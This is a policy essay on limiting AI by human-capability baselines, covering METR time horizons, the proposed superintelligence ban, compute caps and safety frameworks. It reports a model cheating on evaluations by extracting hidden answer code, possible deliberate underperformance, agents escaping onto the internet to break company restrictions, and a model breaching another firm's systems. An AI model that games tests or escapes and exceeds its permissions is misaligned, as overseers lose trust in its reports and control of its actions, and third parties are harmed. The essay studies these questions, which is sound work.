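A regulator who chose to limit whole systems could try to measure each new system's horizon and refuse approval to those above a threshold. But by March 2026, estimates of the horizon had already become uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test suite had few long tasks that the model could not do, so METR could say only roughly where the model's abilities ended. By May, METR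 warned on its web page that all measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating made the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

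METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the figures robust.

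Under a legal limit of 40 hours, the model would have passed on the first way of counting and failed on the other two. A regulator could settle this by writing METR's usual practice into law, so that cheating always counted as failing the task. But the model showed real skill in finding the hidden source code, and someone worried about dangerous abilities would hardly want that to lower its score and help it pass. A model may also underperform on purpose when tested, although METR's *Progress Report* (2025) judged this unlikely for GPT-5 after an automated review of the model's reasoning.

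Even if the tests worked perfectly, human time would be an uneven scale for limiting AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it rose more or less steadily outside that range. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than a jump from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. If a regulator lowered a limit on time horizons from 30 minutes to three, the systems it allowed would be only slightly weaker.

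METR has since tried to extend its measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the results useful. They rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

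A human-capability rule is hard to apply to work such as designing AI evaluations. People at METR do this for a living, so humans can clearly do it. But it is much harder to say how long it takes to come up with a good idea for an evaluation, or to specify in advance what makes one good. A regulator would need a panel of experts to judge both the human's work and the machine's.

Evaluators also have little time to do any of this before a company releases a system. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release in September, and tested it on five tasks. METR was checking whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research, a narrower question than whether it exceeds human ability.

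### The same hours in a laboratory and an office

The critique of METR's charts compared benchmark results with work inside AI companies. It estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave task lengths 41 and 33 times greater, respectively. The OpenAI figure is somewhat uncertain because it includes an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the gap.

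The difference is partly in the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually score the result, whereas an office task may depend on what was said in a meeting last week. Success rates also vary widely by type of work within one company. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run the company's finished models.

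A regulator who tested systems on a benchmark would therefore ban some that were well below human level at office work. Testing them on office work instead could permit systems well above human level on tidy problems, and some dangerous problems may be tidy. Finding a software flaw, for instance, has a clear goal and a test of success.

### Limits inside the machine

The alternative to testing a finished system is to limit its abilities from the start, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy call "artificial stupidity". In a 2018 paper and a shorter 2020 version, *Artificial Stupidity*, they estimate what the human brain can do and suggest limits for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-like ability.

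| Resource | Estimate for people | Suggested limit for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | at most 10¹⁵ bits | about 10 Mb (10⁷ bits); more than 10 Gb is unsafe |
| Working memory | 7 ± 2 items | two or three pointers to items in long-term memory |
| Delay | up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image | an artificial delay that depends on the content |
| Operations | at most 10¹⁷ a second | no more than a person, together with other limits |

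Only some of these limits are set at human level. The 10 Mb storage limit is 100 million times smaller than the highest estimate of the brain's capacity. Trazzi and Yampolskiy chose it because a machine might store knowledge much more efficiently than a brain, and because Turing had suggested that 10⁷ bits could be enough for a machine to pass as human in conversation. They set the danger line at 10 Gb because a machine with that much space could hold a copy of Wikipedia, which they estimate at about 12 Gb compressed. But anyone with a phone can consult Wikipedia too, so this argument works only if the baseline is an unaided human.

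The delay would be longer for harder choices. According to Hick's law, the time a person needs to choose rises in proportion to the information in the choice. For n equally likely options this is log₂ n bits, so the delay for 16 options would be a third longer than for eight (four bits instead of three). A machine could easily follow this formula and respond at about a person's pace, but the delay would not make its choices any worse.

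The numbers match human ability poorly when applied to a language model. The small model from the previous section has ten billion parameters, which take up 80 Gb at eight bits each, eight times the level that Trazzi and Yampolskiy call unsafe. A model that fitted into 10 Mb would have about 1.25 million parameters and could hardly write the tenant's letter. The limit on operations, by contrast, is too loose. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the ten-billion-parameter model could write about ten million words or pieces of words every second, whereas people speak two or three words in that time.

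Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that a brain and a computer use operations for different things. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks and did not necessarily find the most efficient way to think, so a machine could do more with the same number of operations. They conclude that "restricting the number of operations alone is insufficient" and that designers must also specify the machine's algorithms and structure. Laws that cap computing power, which the next section covers, face the same difficulty.

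Estimates of the brain's computing speed are also uncertain. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite both 10¹⁷ operations a second and 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, which is a thousand times lower. They complain that for many tasks nobody has collected standardised data on human limits, and that what is known has not been gathered in one place. They ask data scientists to build a common collection that any AI researcher could consult. METR's times would supply a small part of the data it needs.

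The remaining limits would have to be in software. In a 2018 paper, Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest forbidding the machine to rewrite its own code and giving it some human biases. One is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their plans will take, which they expect would prevent the machine from successfully planning a takeover. But human conspirators presumably share this bias, and some have succeeded anyway. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also warn that designers should add biases cautiously, because some could cause irrational behaviour.

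They also acknowledge larger problems. A machine could get around limits on its hardware by buying computing power online. Their design assumes that AGI will come from using neural networks to emulate the human brain, and they say that an AI under such heavy constraints may not be generally intelligent. They also argue that giving a machine a complete description of human limits is "AI-Hard", meaning at least as hard as matching human ability across the board. Writing that description would require knowing which questions a person could answer in a given time and what mistakes the person would make, which is essentially the table of human ability that a regulator would need.

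### Human limits in computer games

Video games were among the first products to handicap AI on purpose. A computer-controlled soldier can aim perfectly, so designers may give the player time to react by making it miss its first shot or roll across the room before it fires. This works because designers only need the game to be enjoyable and can adjust the handicap until it is.

DeepMind limited how quickly its program AlphaStar could act when playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Players build armies and command dozens of units in real time, so acting quickly is a large advantage, and DeepMind wanted to show that AlphaStar could win by making good decisions.

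In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, each by five games to none. It appeared slower than a person, averaging about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, and taking about 350 milliseconds on average to react.

Many players still called the matches unfair, mainly because an average action rate is a poor measure of speed in the moments that decide a game. DeepMind had allowed AlphaStar up to 50 actions in any five seconds (a rate of 600 a minute), with lower limits over longer periods, and the program could use all 50 in the second or two when they mattered most. In some fights it exceeded 1,000 actions a minute. Professionals also reach high counts, but many of their clicks are repeats that achieve nothing, while AlphaStar's were precise. It could also see everything visible on the map at once, whereas a person has to move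 a camera. MaNa beat a retrained version that had to use a camera.

DeepMind tightened the rules for the version it described in *Nature* that October. AlphaStar had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The old and new limits are not strictly comparable, because the program can do in one action what takes a person several clicks. DeepMind also consulted TLO on whether the conditions were fair. The program then played anonymously against people on the game's public servers. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races and placed above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

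The system was still a very strong player under the tighter limits. OpenAI had a similar result with OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the battle game Dota 2. In 2018 it increased their reaction time from 80 milliseconds to 200, closer to a person's, and reported no visible change in how well they played. It attributed their strength more to teamwork than to reflexes. The following year, the programs beat the reigning world champions.

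A cap on speed doesn't limit the quality of decisions or the amount of practice. DeepMind reported that each of the January programs had played up to 200 years of StarCraft in training. No professional could do that in a lifetime, so AlphaStar exceeded any reasonable limit on training even when it played at a human pace. A regulator who also capped training would risk holding AI systems below human ability, because they usually need far more practice than people to reach the same standard. With ten years of practice, about as much as a professional gets, AlphaStar might have been a poor player.

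Such limits are also unusually easy to enforce in games, because the software records every action and public rankings show how well a very large number of people play. DeepMind could see that its program ranked above 99.8% of players, and could have weakened it further until it ranked in the middle. Nobody has a similar ranking of people who draft contracts. The obvious speed limit there, a typist's pace of 40 words a minute, would make a 5,000-word contract take about two hours to write without changing its contents.

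## How have proposed bans on superintelligence used a human baseline?

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, building an AI system that exceeds human ability could lead to 20 years in prison. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Neither version had left committee by November.

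Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. Their prospects may improve because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. But President Trump, who could veto the bill, told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that Casar now also talks of a "skinny bill" that would target only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI.

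### Two definitions in three weeks

Sanders and Casar announced the Act on 3 September, before they had released its full text. Their summary defined superintelligence as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and included any system that could easily be modified to reach that level. By 23 September, the definition had changed to an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' announcement.

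Both definitions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government, regardless of how its abilities compare with people's.

The sponsors may not have thought the difference mattered much. On the same day as the "match or exceed" summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* described the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence". In a criminal law, though, the difference could decide a case, because a system exactly as good as a person in every domain is illegal only under the first definition. The definitions also differ in how many domains a system must cover. If a regulator recognised 30 domains of human thought, "most" would mean at least 16, while a court might call eight or ten a broad range.

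An earlier Senate bill combines a human baseline with other criteria. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced by Republican Josh Hawley, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to assess systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains, can operate on their own for long periods, and might modify themselves to escape human control. A loose definition does less harm here than in the Sanders and Casar bill, under which a mistake could put someone in prison. If Hawley's programme tested a system that turned out to be well below human level, the developer would only lose some time.

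### A calculator, a chess engine and GPT-6 Astra

Neither definition covers a pocket calculator or a chess engine that beats the world champion, because each outperforms humans in only one domain. The words "or tasks" in the first definition leave a little room to argue that a scientific calculator is covered, since each of its hundreds of functions could be called a task, but a court seems very unlikely to agree. A strict human-capability limit on performance would rule out both the calculator and the chess engine, so the proposed ban is much more permissive in this respect.

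GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is a harder case. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score in July 2025, on an earlier version of the problems, was about 5%. Most adults would presumably score zero, and few mathematicians could solve problems so far outside their own specialities.

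Astra's record is less clear on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. The same model scored 99.9% with other software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Under the first definition, a prosecutor could use the higher score to show that someone could easily modify the system to match people. The definition of 23 September doesn't mention modification, so a company could more easily argue that the lower score is the right one.

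AI still falls well short of professionals at office work. By October, OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help (see the previous section). A model can therefore be far above human level at problems with a clear answer and still be below it at ordinary work that takes a person an afternoon.

Suppose a regulator divides human thought into ten domains, compares a system with qualified professionals in each, and finds it better in four, equal in three and worse in three. A ban using the first definition would cover the system because it matches or exceeds professionals in seven domains, which is surely a broad range, but a ban using the second would not, because it exceeds them in only four, fewer than half.

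Dividing the domains differently can easily reverse the second result. Suppose mathematics is one of the four domains where the system is better than people, and the regulator splits mathematics into algebra, geometry, number theory and statistics. If the system is better in each, it now exceeds people in seven of 13 domains, and the second definition bans it as well, even though the system hasn't changed. The law would need an official list of domains, and companies would lobby over that list.

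The choice of reference human probably matters more than either change of wording. "Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of an ordinary adult, a professional in each field, or the best living expert. The results for Astra under each reading might be as follows.

| System and reference human | "Match or exceed", broad range of domains or tasks | "Exceeds", most domains |
|---|---|---|
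| Pocket calculator, any human | permitted | permitted |
| Chess engine, any human | permitted | permitted |
| Astra, ordinary adult | banned | probably banned |
| Astra, professional in each domain | probably banned | depends on the list of domains |
| Astra, best living expert in each domain | probably permitted | permitted |

The entries for Astra are estimates, since nobody has tested it against people in every domain. The change of wording makes the most difference when the reference human is a professional. If the reference human is an ordinary adult, the second definition may ban a product that OpenAI already sells, although Sanders and Casar present superintelligence as something companies have not yet built.

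### Traits that could lead to superintelligence

The bill would also ban some systems that fall short of superintelligence. It lists six "precursor" traits that might lead to superintelligence, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed any of them, even for use inside a company.

The first trait on the list is an AI's capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include its capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, hack into computers by getting around restrictions, and give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

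None of these tests is based on what a person could do. People can deceive each other and do AI research, so a human-capability limit would allow a machine to do both. The bill would ban the machine because of what those abilities might lead to. This part of the bill is closer to the misuse thresholds in company safety policies, which the next section covers, than to a human baseline.

People disagree about whether the ban on precursors would cover today's AI. Del Schlangen, who wrote the article in Reason, thinks it plainly would. He cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of the use of AI in research. He notes that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier. His best evidence is that the sponsors' own announcement describes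 current models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", which amounts to an admission that the bill would outlaw them.

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* is more reassuring, saying that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That is compatible with Schlangen's reading, because a weak chatbot that only answers questions about train times would stay legal, while the most capable ones, which many people use, would be at risk.

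The list could also cover programs unrelated to superintelligence. A poker program that bluffs can deceive humans, and a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections modifies its own functions. A court could avoid such results by requiring that the trait "could lead to" superintelligence in the particular system. It would then have to predict how that would happen, which AI researchers disagree about.

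Hardly any leading model would escape the ban on precursors, so the choice between "match or exceed" and "exceeds" would make little difference to companies such as OpenAI. Common Dreams reports that Casar told journalists the bill targets recursive self-improvement. If so, a law could name that target without comparing AI to people, as his proposed skinny bill might. Such a law would still need careful drafting. Reason notes that the present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

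### Top human level, and just above it

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* also uses a human baseline, but applies it to autonomy and generality as well as intelligence. The ban would cover a system only if it matched or exceeded the most capable people in all three. It would not cover a calculator or a chess engine, which have neither autonomy nor generality.

Autonomy would probably decide Astra's case. A model that answers questions one at a time leaves each decision to a person, while the same model inside an agent can work for hours without supervision. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than a thousand OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own in July 2026 and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The agents acted with a good deal of autonomy, but that doesn't show they could plan as well as a top human professional.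 Under Aguirre's conditions, a regulator could allow a model as a question-answering tool and forbid the agent built from it, whereas the bill's comparison with human cognition applies equally to both.

His baseline is also more permissive than a comparison with an ordinary adult, because a system must perform at top human level to reach it. A system that worked alone and was as good as a competent lawyer, programmer and chemist would fall short.

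For systems below the ban, Aguirre uses a human baseline to set liability, which would be lighter for developers of AI that performs below expert level at its task. Measuring that level is uncertain, but an error would have milder consequences than under the ban, because a company that misjudged its system would owe more in damages and nobody would go to prison. However, if one program reads X-rays slightly worse than a good radiologist and another slightly better, the maker of the worse program would have the lighter liability on this test alone. This is presumably because an expert can catch a less able system's mistakes, so harm is less likely to go unnoticed. But if the better program makes half as many mistakes, patients are safer with it even when nobody catches its mistakes.

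*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to keep AI below superhuman level at general tasks. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. A general, autonomous system that exactly equals the best people would break Aguirre's limit but be consistent with the aim of *A Narrow Path*. The two versions of the Act differ in much the same way.

Machines' strengths are so uneven that hardly any system will be exactly at human level. A rule that bans systems only when they are superhuman at everything would therefore apply very late, while one that bans them when they are superhuman at anything would ban calculators. Every proposal of this kind has to choose a threshold between the two. "Across most domains" is one such threshold, and there is no obvious reason to prefer it to a third of domains or nine-tenths.

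### Why the proposals turn to computing power

The Act's pause avoids these problems by using a measure with no reference human or list of domains. While the new Department of Artificial Intelligence hired staff and wrote safety rules, nobody could train or modify an "advanced" system or release a new one. The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that the head of the department would adjust the figure every year.

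The draft *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, relies on the same measure. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and have inspectors monitor smaller ones. Aguirre's cap for training is 10²⁷, a thousand times higher, although all three proposals are meant to stop roughly the same thing.

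Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. The ten-billion-parameter model from earlier sections, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need 9 × 10²³ operations, just under MIRI's limit. A 400-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which Aguirre's cap would allow, but the Act's pause would cover and MIRI's draft would forbid.

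Computing power has a large practical advantage over human ability as the basis for a limit. A developer knows how much a training run will use before it begins, so nobody has to build a system to find out whether it is forbidden. Large training runs are also hard to hide. If one AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. Few companies own that many chips, which come from a handful of factories and use a lot of electricity. An inspector can count chips much more easily than measure skills, and two governments that distrust each other could agree on the count.

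The measure loses any fixed connection to human ability. The previous section gave two estimates of how fast a human brain works, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁴ operations a second. A child would pass 10²⁵ operations soon after turning three on the higher estimate, but a person would need about 3,200 years on the lower one. The 10²⁵ threshold is a guess at the scale above which models become worth worrying about, and does not mark the point where they match an adult, a professional or anyone else.

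Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the operations needed to train a given model halved every year, the 400-billion-parameter model would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ after three years, less than half the Act's threshold. The yearly adjustment could keep up if officials knew how fast methods were improving, but companies treat some of those methods as trade secrets. A falling threshold would also cover more developers, including universities, and would be harder to enforce by counting chips, because fewer chips would be enough to cross it.

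Some gains need no extra training. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with different software around the same model. Besides a cap on training, Aguirre proposes a cap on the rate at which a system computes while running, which would limit developers who try to improve a model by letting it think faster or run in more copies. Neither cap would prevent gains from better software that uses no more computation.

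A compute cap also covers too much. A very large model trained only to forecast the weather could pass 10²⁵ operations without being able to write a sentence, and the pause would stop its developers from updating it. Casar told reporters that the Act would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reports. Most protein-prediction systems would be unaffected, but only because they use far less computation than the threshold. A much larger successor to AlphaFold would fall under the pause, however harmless its work.

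These faults matter less if the threshold only decides which systems are reviewed. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and obtain final approval before releasing it. A weather model could pass this review quickly. A threshold that covers the wrong systems does much more harm in a permanent ban, which may be why the Act defines its permanent prohibition by human ability instead.

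### The objection to banning an outcome

The permanent prohibition bans an outcome without specifying which actions lead to it. A standard legal objection to criminal laws of this kind is that they are vague. American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person could not tell from it what is forbidden, partly because a vague law lets prosecutors choose their targets. An engineer who starts a training run doesn't know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Because the Act makes developing a superintelligent system an offence, she may already have broken the law by the time tests show what she has built.

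The part of the definition about destroying or disempowering humanity is even harder to apply, because no one can run a test that would settle whether a system meets it. A trial would depend on experts' predictions of what a system might be able to do against the world's governments, and experts disagree enormously about that. Schuett's doubts about a statutory definition of superintelligence, described in the first section, are more serious here because the penalty is prison.

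Caleb Max, head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, which favours business-friendly AI laws, makes both complaints in TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. He calls the penalties badly defined and probably unconstitutional, and adds that some executives might say their companies have already passed the bill's limit, which would make it a ban on AI in practice. The association's members have an obvious interest in the bill's failure, but his point about executives is fair, because companies that advertise their models as better than human experts would have trouble denying in court that they had passed the limit.

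The bill partly addresses the objection. The Standard reports that the prison sentences apply to people who break certain provisions recklessly, which in criminal law generally means that they knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. An engineer with no reason to expect a superintelligent result would not be guilty. But people at the leading companies have publicly warned of this risk. A prosecutor could quote an executive's speeches to show that he knew of it, and a cautious developer who wrote down her worries would be easier to convict than one who never looked into the risk.

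According to TRT Haber, ControlAI welcomed the decision to define superintelligence by its capacity to overpower the federal government because this definition targets the AI that could cause human extinction without requiring lawmakers to predict how such a system would work. A law that specified 10²⁵ operations and a particular type of network might be useless within a few years, but the capacity to overthrow a government would be dangerous whatever technology produced it.

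Which side is right depends mostly on whether anyone can estimate that capacity before it is used. If an agency could do so even roughly, it could publish tests, which would give developers fair warning and remove most of the legal objection. Without such tests, officials would in effect decide case by case which systems were illegal. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, agrees with the sponsors that Congress should act quickly, but thinks the bill neglects other approaches, such as independent bodies to verify companies' safety practices. Those bodies would also be useful under a ban, since someone would have to produce the evidence.

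Supporters can also defend the human baseline on political grounds, because the public understands "smarter than human" and few voters have a view on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In an Associated Press interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, Sanders asked whether anyone wants a superintelligence that "becomes smarter than human beings" and could act outside human control. A law that people can explain to each other is easier to pass and harder to weaken quietly. Lawmakers can leave the technical thresholds to an agency, as they do with food and medicines.

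This is a good argument for stating a law's purpose that way, but a weaker one for defining an offence that way, because people who agree with the phrase may be thinking of different machines. Someone who thinks of a robot that outwits every general on Earth can support a ban without wanting to lose a chatbot that already knows more law than they do. Both are "smarter than human" in some sense, and the definition of 23 September could cover either.

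The meaning of "superintelligence" is also unsettled. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, Trump announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams judged from his remarks that he did not know the term had a specific meaning. If the new usage catches on, voters who hear that Congress wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably think it wants to ban AI.

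## Would the limit stop dangerous uses?

People committed fraud, broke into computer networks and made weapons before AI could help them, so a human-capability limit would let AI do much of this work too. The swindler's letter in the first section is a mild example of a harmful use the rule would allow. Network attacks are a more serious example, and there is now some evidence of how well AI carries them out and how long they take people.

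### A 20-hour attack

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated attack on a company's network that the institute uses to test AI models. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around the network to complete control of it, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

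Suppose the law uses a trained professional as the reference human and sets the effort bound at 40 hours. It would then permit AI to carry out this attack, which would take the professional an estimated 20 hours. If that estimate were too low by a factor of 2.3, the error that METR's human times could contain, the true figure would be 46 hours. The law would then forbid this attack, but only by luck, and it would still permit a slightly shorter one.

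Lowering the bound to 16 hours would forbid the whole attack, along with every harmless job that takes a professional more than two working days. An attacker could also easily evade the limit by asking for one step at a time, since the 32 steps take a person about 37 minutes each on average. Using an untrained adult as the reference human would work better against attackers, because few such people could break into a company's network. But few of them could write a computer program or draft a merger agreement either, so AI would have to stop doing those too.

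The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The AI Security Institute concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access. That is somewhat reassuring about the model, but a human-capability limit wouldn't rule out attacks on well-defended networks, because human professionals break into those too. OpenAI judges in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Security researchers find such flaws for a living, so a limit based on what experts can do would permit AI to look for at least some of them.

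### Is it enough that hacking is illegal?

A defender of the limit can reply that it was never meant to replace criminal law. Breaking into a network is a crime with or without AI, and the limit isn't a bad rule just because it fails to prevent crimes that other laws cover.

But criminal law has been easier to rely on because few people know how to do the most harmful things. Suppose 10,000 people in a country could carry out the 20-hour attack, and one person in 10,000 would do so given the ability. The police should then expect one attacker. If AI gives the same ability to ten million people, they should expect 1,000. These invented numbers show why a task can become more dangerous when AI does it, even if some people could always do it. Criminal law is also of little use when a model acts without instructions, because there is no criminal user to deter. In one such case, reported in Axios'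 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

A user-relative baseline deals with the first of these problems. If AI could do for each person only what that person could already do, the number of potential attackers in the country would stay at 10,000, although each could work faster.

### A ban on nearly all uplift

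One way to measure uplift, the extra ability that AI gives a person, is as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = p₁ − p₀

A user-relative baseline permits a use of AI only if the person already has a high chance of completing the task without it. If the law requires that chance to be at least 90%, AI can raise it by at most 10 percentage points. The law would forbid AI to help someone whose chance would rise from 20% to 90%, a gain of 70 points, because they start below the threshold.

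A user-relative limit is close to a ban on uplift, since AI could save people time but not help them do things they couldn't do themselves. It would stop a novice from getting help with a weapon. It would also stop a shopkeeper who can't program from getting a stock-keeping program, and a patient who can't read a scan report from having it explained. Most people use AI for some things they can't do well themselves, so the rule would forbid much useful help to prevent a small amount of dangerous help.

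A user-relative baseline would also miss dangerous users who are already skilled. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Trained scientists could presumably have done some of that work without Claude, so the baseline would permit AI to do that part for them.

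### Where safety rules apply the comparison

AI companies use uplift in their safety policies without banning most useful help, because they apply the comparison only to a short list of severe harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that helps a million shopkeepers write programs provides a lot of uplift, but the framework doesn't count it because it doesn't contribute to these harms.

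In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the threshold that OpenAI calls High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. "Counterfactual" means that only the help the model adds to those tools counts. If a novice could have got equally far with a 2021 search engine, the model has not reached the threshold, even if its answers look alarming. In the terms of the second section, OpenAI has specified the reference human (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) and the tools, but not the number of hours or the success rate. Deciding what is "meaningful" also requires a good deal of judgement.

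When a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI's policy is to put safeguards in place before releasing it, such as training it to refuse harmful requests and watching for users who get around the refusals. Reaching the threshold doesn't make the model illegal or stop it from answering questions about biology.

OpenAI also tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that with existing tools and without advanced AI, the same outcome was not possible at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost. Like a human-capability limit, this test sets aside harms that people can already cause. But an attack that only a few experts could carry out in 2021 is net new if AI lets a novice do it. A human-capability limit with an expert as the reference human would ignore that change.

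The cyber thresholds include no comparison with human ability. A model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, even though human hackers do the same.

Anthropic has also measured help to people with limited training. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. A model could reach the first threshold without reaching the second, because a state already employs people with the training a novice lacks. The current policy, version 3.0, dates from February 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a voluntary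 framework, so the company can revise it again.

### California's exclusion for public information

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law excludes risks from information a model provides if people can get substantially the same information from a public source other than a general-purpose AI model. For example, a developer does not have to treat its model's ability to repeat a published chemistry paper as a catastrophic risk.

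This exclusion is a kind of human baseline, but it covers only information. It wouldn't apply to a model that carries out the 20-hour attack itself, even if every technique the model used were in a public manual.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the California law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, far lower figures than those in the Preparedness Framework. Its loss-of-control risks include a model acting on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This also compares AI with people, but by what a person may lawfully do instead of what a person can do. For dangerous tasks that is a much better comparison, because people can commit these crimes, so a limit based on human ability would not rule them out.

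### Why compare with 2021?

OpenAI set its baseline at 2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT became widely available. Without a fixed date, each new model would make the next one look safer. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous procedure with 2021 tools, and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.1. A regulator who compared each model with the previous one would see an increase of only a tenth each time. A comparison with 2021 would show that, after ten models, the novice's chance had risen to about 13% (0.05 × 1.1¹⁰), more than two and a half times the original.

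OpenAI uses a fixed baseline date for AI research too. A model reaches High in that category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

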